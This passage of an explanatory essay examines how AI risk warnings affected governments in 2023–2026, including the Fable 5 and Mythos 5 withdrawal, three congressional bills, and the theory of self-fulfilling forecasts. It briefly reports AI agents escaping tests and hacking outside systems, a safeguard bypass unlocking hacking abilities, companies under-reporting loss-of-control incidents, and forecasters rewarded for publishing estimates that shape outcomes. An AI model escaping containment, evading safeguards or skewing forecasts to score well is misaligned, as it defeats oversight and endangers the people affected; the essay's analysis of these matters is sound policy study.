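The third suspicion is that worrying about extinction makes people less concerned about biased software, false information or lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

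Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms, which already concerned them more than extinction did. With a sample that large, a substantial distraction effect would probably have shown up.

The experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading a few headlines. Space on front pages and in legislative calendars is more limited than people's capacity to worry, so talk of extinction could still displace other subjects there. There is little sign that this happened in 2026. Concern about present harms seems instead to have helped the warning about a future one. By Lichtenberg's account, anger about data centres and electricity bills made people more willing to listen to Coxon.

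### Motive and effect

Of the three suspicions, Karpf's version of the second holds up best. Developers can be sincerely afraid and still ask for restraint that suits them, in words they choose. For example, OpenAI helped draft the July statement, which contained no demands on the company.

Knowing the motives behind the warnings would not settle what effect they had. Hubinger did not appear to be trying to sell shares when he gave his 10% estimate, but if some investors took it as proof that Anthropic was close to something enormously powerful, it still helped pay for the next models. An executive who exaggerated the danger to impress customers might frighten a rival into admitting evaluators, and so accidentally reduce the risk of catastrophe by as much as a sincere warning could.

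Motive matters more to a reader deciding whether to believe an estimate. Coxon's resignation probably cost him millions of dollars in shares, which is good evidence that his alarm is sincere, though not that he is right. Anthropic gave up six weeks of pretraining after raising $81 billion in a share sale, and much of that money can go towards building more capable models. If the money brings dangerous AI forward by more than six weeks, giving up the pretraining will not have offset the acceleration.

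## What governments did after warnings

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no government imposed a moratorium.

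The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The statement contained no specific demands, and politicians found it much easier to use than the letter. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in September, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October. Neither the letter nor the statement included a risk estimate.

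Eight days after the statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The timing suggests cause and effect, but the British government had begun some of this work before either warning:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | Britain announces a taskforce to develop its own large AI models |
| 22 March | Pause letter |
| 29 March | A government white paper proposes light regulation, with no new regulator |
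| 24 April | The taskforce gets £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak discusses risks, including "existential threats", with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park |

The institute grew out of the taskforce, which was originally meant to help Britain compete. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay in April calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". So the money and the plan for the taskforce came before the warnings, but the warnings probably changed its purpose. Sunak's explanation supports this. He said in October that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies building it, and that they should not be "marking their own homework".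 He also told the public not to lose sleep over extinction and said he would not rush to regulate.

Three of the statement's signers had met Sunak in his office six days before it came out, so he might have called the summit without it. But the public statement made the subject respectable, which must have helped him invite other governments. At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

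President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself, heard a cloned voice and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. If Biden wasn't already worried, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". By this account, the demonstrations and the film helped persuade him.

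### Backlash

In a *backlash*, people who think a warning is false or self-serving oppose precautions more strongly than they would have without it.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the religious and science-fiction language of 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable. He thought it was already clear in those years that the subject would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked".

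American policy did turn. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced during the Bletchley summit. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the reasons officials gave mostly had nothing to do with the tone of the warnings:

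- Trump had promised to cancel the order in December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed it, and complained about censorship.
- The Republican platform of 2024 said that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".
- The document that rescinded it also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, most of them unrelated to AI.
- When he renamed the institute, Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

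A new president who disliked his predecessor's policies would probably have scrapped the order whatever tone the warnings had taken.

Some officials' remarks about the people giving the warnings are better evidence of a backlash. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said people should be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, since the rules may be for the company's own benefit. That August, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks also accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

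This is evidence of a backlash, but it does not support Amodei's explanation. Anthropic's warnings were the sober kind he recommends, and critics attacked them as fiercely as any others. Sacks objected to what he saw as the company's motive.

Amodei has since given another explanation for the lack of action. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he says most policymakers were hard to convince because AI still looked mundane, "similar perhaps to the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". If that was the main obstacle, a calmer tone in 2023 would have achieved little. In his view, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, made the danger "undeniable". Within months of his January essay, the White House was drafting an order on reviewing new models before release, which would not have happened so fast if the issue had been truly gridlocked.

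A backlash raises the risk of catastrophe only if policy ends up weaker than it would have been without any warnings. In 2025, US policy mostly returned to what it had been before 2023, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) remained in place. The closest it came to ending up weaker was a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

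### The executive order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but rejected it hours before, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Accounts differ on how much he cut. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

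Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

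The only reason the order gives for the review is that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". It contains no risk estimate and doesn't mention any incident, extinction, loss of control or China, though it does promise to protect American technology from theft by "adversaries". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift since Biden's order from AI safety (such as making systems share human values) to AI security (such as protection from cyberattacks).

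Mythos Preview is the most likely cause of the order. Nearly all of its measures concern hacking, which the model had proved able to do. Someone persuaded by an estimated 10% risk of extinction would presumably have wanted tests for other dangers too. On 10 June Amodei called for mandatory tests for four risks (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research) and for the government to have the power to block any model that failed them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

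### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two days later the government took one of Anthropic's own models, Fable 5, off the market. The company had released it to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 was built on Mythos 5, a stronger model that only a limited group could use, and had safeguards to keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that people could get round these safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was reportedly responding to the administration's request for feedback. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials then spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence.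 Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, so its reasons have to come from other sources:

| Source | Reason |
|---|---|
| Officials quoted by Fox Business | A demonstrated flaw, and Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to it |
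| The letter, as described by Mayer Brown | AI is an emerging technology essential to national security; military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get the models |
| Anthropic | A narrow bypass that had exposed only minor, already known flaws |
| Some critics quoted by Kahn | A political grudge |

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that experts at Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes this, saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable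 5 down within 90 minutes.

The mention of China looks more like a legal basis than a motive. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one of the two powers in the letter exists to keep technology from military intelligence services in particular countries. The department had no precedent for using that power against all foreigners. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep an AI model from the British.

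A grudge against Anthropic is plausible, because in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it wouldn't let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. But officials were probably worried about hacking as well. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the first release of its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and OpenAI had no such quarrel with the administration.

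Anthropic's own warnings may have contributed to the government's action. The company had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that it had brought this on itself. If a company describes its product as "a munition in every press release", he wrote, a government will eventually believe it. A policy expert told Fox Business that a company that leads the conversation on safety and then seems slow to fix a problem should expect a tough response. These are only opinions, but they could help explain the government's choice of target. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, two models had demonstrated the same ability, and the government acted against the one whose maker had talked most about danger. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon could also explain the choice, as could the much stronger model underneath Fable 5.

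The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and dropped all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Lutnick's letter cited as a reason Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security problems proactively. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). In October the rules for reviewing new models were still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system, although the June order had disclaimed a mandatory one.

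### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let states keep stronger laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
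- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, which would make pacing a legal duty.

None of these proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would not have to follow them until July 2028.

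The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act explained their reasons in a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs cited models that break out of tests and hack other companies. Beyer cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy, the only Republican, mentioned neither incidents nor warnings and said that companies should show they had done their homework.

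Schiff gave the warnings more credit. Five days after Coxon's resignation, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "We must heed their call", referring to AI experts and executives. He also pointed to rogue AI agents, the unexpected speed of progress, and the need not to fall behind China. He said he had been hearing about the "existential threat to humankind" for years, but warnings alone had not led him to propose a licensing system. The September warnings came after an incident that seemed to support them.

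The essay also contains the clearest sign that a published text changed what a legislator wanted. Amodei had proposed that AI companies voluntarily let independent monitors work inside them. The next day, Schiff praised the idea and wanted to make it compulsory.

The FRONTIER Act changed between July and December. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, on keeping pace with AI, preventing catastrophic risk and keeping America in the lead. His version was meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte's name is not on it. The autumn's warnings may have made Democrats more ambitious, but the party had also just won control of the next Congress and had less need to compromise.

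Here are the reasons that officials gave in public for each American measure of 2026:

| Measure | Risk estimate | Warning | Capability | Incident | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | no | no | yes | no | "adversaries" |
| Export controls | no | no | yes | no | China and Russia |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | no | no | rapid progress | no | American leadership |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff's September essay) | no | yes | rapid progress | yes | China |
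| SAFE AI Act | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The first column of the table is empty. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% had spread worldwide, but none of these officials repeated it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups also left it out when they wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers, and called the risks "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential".

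Estimates may have persuaded some officials who then gave other reasons, because it is easier to defend a law by pointing to a break-in that happened than to a probability nobody can check. Still, if estimates had much direct influence on legislators, at least one legislator would probably have cited a number.

### Experiments on changing officials' minds

An experiment in Brazil may help explain why published risk estimates have so little effect on governments. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues worked with 2,150 municipalities. They told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. So evidence can change what officials do, at least when the policy is cheap, has few opponents and brings in money, none of which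 is true of slowing AI development.

In survey experiments for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) showed officials, development workers and researchers the results of programmes such as cash grants to poor families. Participants changed their opinions more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. If officials respond to AI risk estimates in the same way, they will underreact to alarming ones and give a careful survey hardly more weight than one person's guess.

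Officials seem to be more careful when they are given probabilities as numbers instead of words. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, asked national security professionals to judge risky proposals. Those who read the chances as percentages were less willing to support risky action, and more willing to wait for further information, than those who read them in words. A percentage might therefore lead an executive to delay releasing a model, but it might also lead a legislator to delay a law if passing it seems risky.

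*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) tested whether argument can change estimates of AI risk. The study brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They exchanged arguments for months and could win money for being persuasive. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

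*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks working through their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

None of these experiments gave officials AI risk estimates. In a better test, researchers would send legislators' staff a briefing randomly assigned to include a risk estimate, an account of the attack on Hugging Face, both, or neither. They would then record which offices asked for a meeting or backed a bill.

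### Whether stories of risk narrow the choices

A warning might change which policies a government considers, even if the government doesn't accept any particular risk estimate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that this influence is mostly bad. They compared three manifestos: one by MIRI, which expects AI to kill everyone unless the world halts its development; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed up technology; and one by the DAIR institute, which cares most about harm to marginalised groups.

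They found that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their own remedy, which is a global "off switch" for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and grassroots resistance for DAIR. They argue that policymakers who accept such a story overlook ordinary alternatives, such as watching how AI systems behave in use and adjusting the rules. One of their examples is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, which they think reduced a complicated social problem to a measure of computing power.

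The study covers only one text from each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. To show that a story narrowed the choices, they would need a case where a government was considering an option and dropped it because of the story. Biden's order is a poor example because it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

The events of 2026 count more directly against Oldenburg and Papyshev. People talked about extinction more that autumn than ever before, and Congress ended the year with more options than it had at the start: licences, outside audits, incident reports, liability for what models do, government inspectors and limits on the speed of AI development. Several of these involve the same continuous monitoring that Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend.

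Their argument works better against the idea that the US is in a race with China. They quote Trump's January 2025 order, which says the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI. An official who starts from that goal will tend to see any rule as a handicap.

### Whether companies learn to say less

In Europe, developers' disclosures seem to have drawn regulators' attention. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission was plainly responding to incidents. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, though some lawyers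 argue that a research exemption covers these tests.

A developer that had a similar accident and kept quiet would not have received those questions. Suppose that disclosing an accident costs a company C, that outsiders would otherwise discover it with probability d, and that being caught hiding it costs F. The company does better by disclosing only if

C < d × F.

If disclosure costs €50 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, being caught has to cost more than €500 million for disclosure to be cheaper than staying silent. If the chance of discovery is 80%, it only has to cost more than €62.5 million. OpenAI's disclosure in July was an easy case because Hugging Face had noticed the break-in on its own, whereas accidents that nobody outside the company can see are harder.

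Risk estimates and warnings are even easier to withhold, since a company has no duty to publish its employees' fears. After June, a cautious lawyer at any developer could cite Fable 5 as a reason not to call a model dangerous. The government's secrecy makes this worse, because Anthropic couldn't be sure whether its own warnings had counted against it, and a company that doesn't know what provoked a regulator may avoid everything that might have.

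Companies have so far shown little sign of stopping their warnings. OpenAI disclosed its breach three weeks after the controls ended, and the heads of several developers called for a slowdown in September. Anthropic, which had suffered most, allowed Hubinger to publish his estimate and later let in outside evaluators. Perhaps fear of what the models might do outweighed the pressure to keep quiet. The disruption was also fairly small, since Fable 5 was back within three weeks.

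The evidence on incidents is more worrying. ARI complained in its letter that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports had been insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate. Neither ARI nor Arnold showed that companies had become more secretive since June. To show that, someone would have to compare the developers' safety reports from before and after the controls, and check them against incidents that became known in other ways.

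Mandatory reporting would raise the penalty for hiding an accident, by making it an offence, and investigators would raise the chance of detection. A 2025 California law already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that its implementation will affect AI governance around the world. But a law that makes companies report incidents such as a model escaping can't easily make employees say how likely they think AI is to kill everyone. If governments want to keep hearing those estimates, they will have to avoid punishing the companies whose staff give them.

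## Estimates that stay correct after people react to them

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30% if she publishes nothing, and that publishing "30%" would frighten developers into precautions that halve it. Her estimate would then be twice the actual risk. If she publishes 15% instead, developers will be less frightened and take fewer precautions, so the risk will be higher than she said. She needs a figure that is still right after developers react to it.

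A *response function*, g, gives the actual risk that results when she publishes a particular estimate and people act on it. If she publishes p, the risk becomes g(p). An estimate is *self-consistent* if

p = g(p).

How many self-consistent estimates there are depends on how people react. Here are three invented reactions:

- Developers take precautions in proportion to the published figure, so that g(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p.
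- A government ignores any figure below 20%. At 20% or above, it passes a law that cuts the risk from 30% to 10%.
- A figure of 15% or more persuades rival developers that AI is extremely powerful, and they start a race that raises the risk from 5% to 30%.

| Published estimate | Risk with gradual precautions | Risk with the law | Risk with the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.5% | 30% | 5% |
| 10% | 25% | 30% | 5% |
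| 15% | 22.5% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

With gradual precautions, 20% is self-consistent. With the law, no estimate is. With the race, both 5% and 30% are.

The first answer comes from setting p = 0.30 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.30 and so p = 0.20. A forecaster who doesn't know the formula can still get there by revising. She publishes 30%, sees the risk fall to 15%, publishes that, sees the risk rise to 22.5%, and so on:

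30% → 15% → 22.5% → 18.75% → 20.6% → 19.7% → …

Every revision overshoots, but the error halves each time because the slope of g is −0.5. After five revisions, her estimate is off by no more than a third of a percentage point.

If she does know g, she should calculate the sequence privately and publish only the final estimate. Developers who have watched an estimate go from 30% to 15% and back to 22.5% may stop believing it, which would change g. Some reactions are also hard to undo, as the missile gap showed.

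### Why a self-consistent estimate usually exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a public forecast may act in ways that make it false. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and never jumps when the forecast changes by a tiny amount. Perdomo (2025) recounts this history in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

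A graph of g shows why. The horizontal axis is the published estimate and the vertical axis is the actual risk, both from 0 to 1, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. At the left edge the estimate is 0 and the risk can't be less than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the estimate is 1 and the risk can't be more than 1, so the curve ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any point where they meet is a self-consistent estimate.

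Simon applied this to elections. A poll that puts a candidate ahead may win her extra votes (a bandwagon effect) or lead some voters to back her opponent out of sympathy (an underdog effect). If votes shift smoothly as the published figure changes, there is at least one figure that would match the result if it were published.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this figure, or establish whether there is only one or whether its effects are good. Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the theorem's conditions normally hold, but Harel collects cases where one of them, continuity, fails. In a town with ten voters, for example, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%. Newspapers round 42.8752% to 43%. Shoppers who would pay $39.99 for something may refuse to pay $40.

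How much this matters depends on the size of the jump. If g jumps across the diagonal, the best available estimate is wrong by at most half the jump. For ten voters who switch one at a time, that is five percentage points, and for ten million voters it is too small to notice. A big jump requires many people, or a few powerful ones, to change course at the same figure. Thousands of wheat growers will each change course at a different figure, so the total area they plant changes fairly smoothly. In AI, a few companies and two governments make most of the decisions that matter, so large jumps are more plausible.

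### When revising works

Computer scientists encountered the same problem in machine learning. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a borrower will probably default. The bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its current name. When a model's predictions change the data, companies usually retrain it on the latest data, much as a forecaster revises an estimate. A prediction is *stable* if retraining on the data it produced gives the same prediction. For a single probability, "stable" and "self-consistent" mean the same thing.

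Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable prediction if

εβ/γ < 1.

ε is the most the outcomes can move when the model changes by one unit. β limits how quickly the slope of the penalty for errors can change, and γ is the penalty's minimum curvature. When the prediction is one probability and the penalty is the squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition requires the slope of g to stay between −1 and 1 without getting arbitrarily close to either.

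If readers react more strongly than this, revising can fail even though a correct estimate exists. Suppose that g(p) = 0.60 − 1.5p, or zero where this is negative. The self-consistent estimate is 24%. A forecaster who starts at 30% gets

30% → 15% → 37.5% → 3.75% → 54.4% → 0% → 60% → 0% → 60% → …

and alternates between complacency and alarm forever. She can fix this by revising less. If she moves only a fifth of the way towards the risk she observes, she gets 30%, 27%, 25.5% and 24.75%, and the error halves at each step. (This is a simple version of a method that Perdomo and colleagues call repeated gradient descent.) A forecaster who suspects a strong reaction should therefore change her published figure gradually.

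Making many linked predictions consistent with one another is much harder. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a proof that, when predictions strongly influence outcomes, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

### When no estimate is correct

Changing the estimate gradually doesn't help with the law that takes effect at 20%. If the forecaster publishes 30%, the government acts and the risk falls to 10%. If she then publishes 10%, the government relaxes and the risk returns to 30%. The least inaccurate figure she can publish is exactly 20%, which is ten points too high because it triggers the law. Perdomo and colleagues give a starker example, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Each retraining then switches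 the prediction between 1 and 0, and it never settles.

Thresholds like this are common. Farina and Perdomo mention public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff end up more likely to graduate than students just above it. A law that required an audit whenever the median answer in a survey of AI researchers passed 20% could make it impossible for that median to be correct.

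There is again a self-consistent estimate if readers are unsure where the threshold is. Suppose the chance that the government acts rises steadily from zero at a published figure of 15% to certainty at 25%. Between those figures g(p) = 0.60 − 2p, and 20% is self-consistent. At 20%, the government has an even chance of acting, so the risk is the average of 10% and 30%. But the slope is −2, so a forecaster who starts at 30% and fully revises the estimate each time still alternates between 30% and 10%.

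A forecaster can also choose at random which estimate to publish. Perdomo shows that randomised forecasts can be right on average however people react, even if g jumps. In the case of the law, she could toss a coin to choose between publishing 19.9% and 20%. The law would then pass half the time, and the risk would average 20%. A reader who treats the two figures as the same number would find her forecasts correct on average, but a reader who knows about the threshold could fault them, because the risk is always 10% after she publishes 20% and always 30% after she publishes 19.9%.

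Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result about methods with *no regret*, meaning that in the long run their average penalty is no worse than that of the best fixed prediction in hindsight. Picking at random from all the predictions such a method has published gives a stable mixture. One simple method is to publish the average of all the risks observed so far. With the law, a forecaster who starts at 30% would next publish 10%, 20%, 16.7%, 20%, 18%, 20% and so on. Her figures settle around the threshold, and the government acts about half the time.

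These results suit weekly forecasts, such as how many break-ins AI agents will attempt. They are of little use for a single estimate of extinction risk, because they concern accuracy averaged over many events and extinction can happen only once. Even repeated forecasts may require publishing too many models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that the number needed under the no-regret approach grows as a power of the accuracy required, and looks for ways to reduce it.

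### When two estimates are correct

In the race example, a forecaster who publishes 5% will be right, and so will one who publishes 30%. They may be equally honest and skilled. But publishing 30% rather than 5% adds 25 percentage points of risk, and the forecaster who does so can then cite the race as proof of her foresight, much as whoever started the rumour in Merton's story could cite the bank's failure.

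Either figure would be accurate once published, so the author has to choose on other grounds. The obvious reason to choose 5% is that it leaves everybody safer. She isn't lying if she publishes it, because it will be true.

She has less choice if other people publish too. Suppose that one prominent estimate of 15% or more is enough to start the race. If a colleague has already published 30%, her estimate of 5% is now false. Revising it won't bring the risk back down, because anyone who starts at 15% or above ends at 30% and stays there, while anyone who starts lower ends at 5%. The first estimate to reach a wide audience therefore matters far more here than later corrections.

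(Whether published forecasts have in fact helped to start an AI race is a historical question, and the evidence so far is mixed.)

Even when only one estimate is self-consistent, it can differ from the one that does the most good. With gradual precautions, 20% is correct, but publishing 60% would bring the risk down to zero. A forecaster who cared only about safety might therefore publish 60%. This would work only while people believed her, and they would have good reason to stop once they learned she had chosen the figure for its effect.

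### Paying forecasters for accuracy

It might seem that rewarding forecasters for accuracy would at least lead them to publish self-consistent estimates. In general it doesn't.

Forecasting contests often use the *Brier score*, a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't influence the event minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance is 20%, her expected penalty is 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.17 if she reports 30%.

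If her forecast does influence the event, her expected penalty is

[p − g(p)]² + g(p)[1 − g(p)].

The first part measures how wrong she is. The second measures how hard the event is to predict, and it is zero when the event is certain or impossible and largest when the chance is 50%. Ordinarily she can't change the second part, but here she can because people react to her estimate. She may therefore benefit from publishing a slightly wrong figure that makes the event easier to predict.

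The figure with the lowest expected penalty, if it lies between 0 and 1, satisfies

p − g(p) = (slope of g) × (p − 0.5).

So she reports a self-consistent estimate only if her figure has no influence at the margin or happens to be 50%. Some examples:

| Response function | Self-consistent estimate | Figure with the lowest penalty | Actual risk if she publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 − 0.5p | 20% | 27.5% | 16.25% |
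| 0.11 − 0.1p | 10% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.05 + 0.5p | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.45 + 0.5p | 90% | 100% | 95% |

When alarm leads to precautions, as in the top two rows, the forecaster exaggerates the risk. When alarm feeds a race and the risk is low, she reports no risk. Both errors make people slightly safer, because she is rewarded for accuracy and a rare catastrophe is easier to predict than a fairly common one. But once the risk is above 50%, the easiest way to make the outcome more predictable is to make catastrophe nearly certain. In the bottom row, the reward for accuracy raises the risk from 90% to 95%.

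Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied this problem with AI forecasters in mind. (Evan Hubinger mentored two of the researchers.) In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

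g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under the Brier score, however, the best strategy is to announce that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected penalty is 0.054. Publishing the correct and much less harmful 10% costs 0.09. The forecaster does better by nearly guaranteeing the disaster.

Something like this can happen in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and uses models of patients' chances of dying as a running example. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Anyone checking the model's record would count the prediction as correct.

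Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one self-consistent estimate exists but the forecaster scores better by publishing a different one. Under fairly mild conditions, this almost always happens when a smooth response function is chosen at random. In their simulations of 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is not negligible.

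Several repairs are possible, though none is very practical for AI catastrophe:

- For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like, provided the slope of g has a known limit. But the stakes then vary absurdly, so that a forecaster might get millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.
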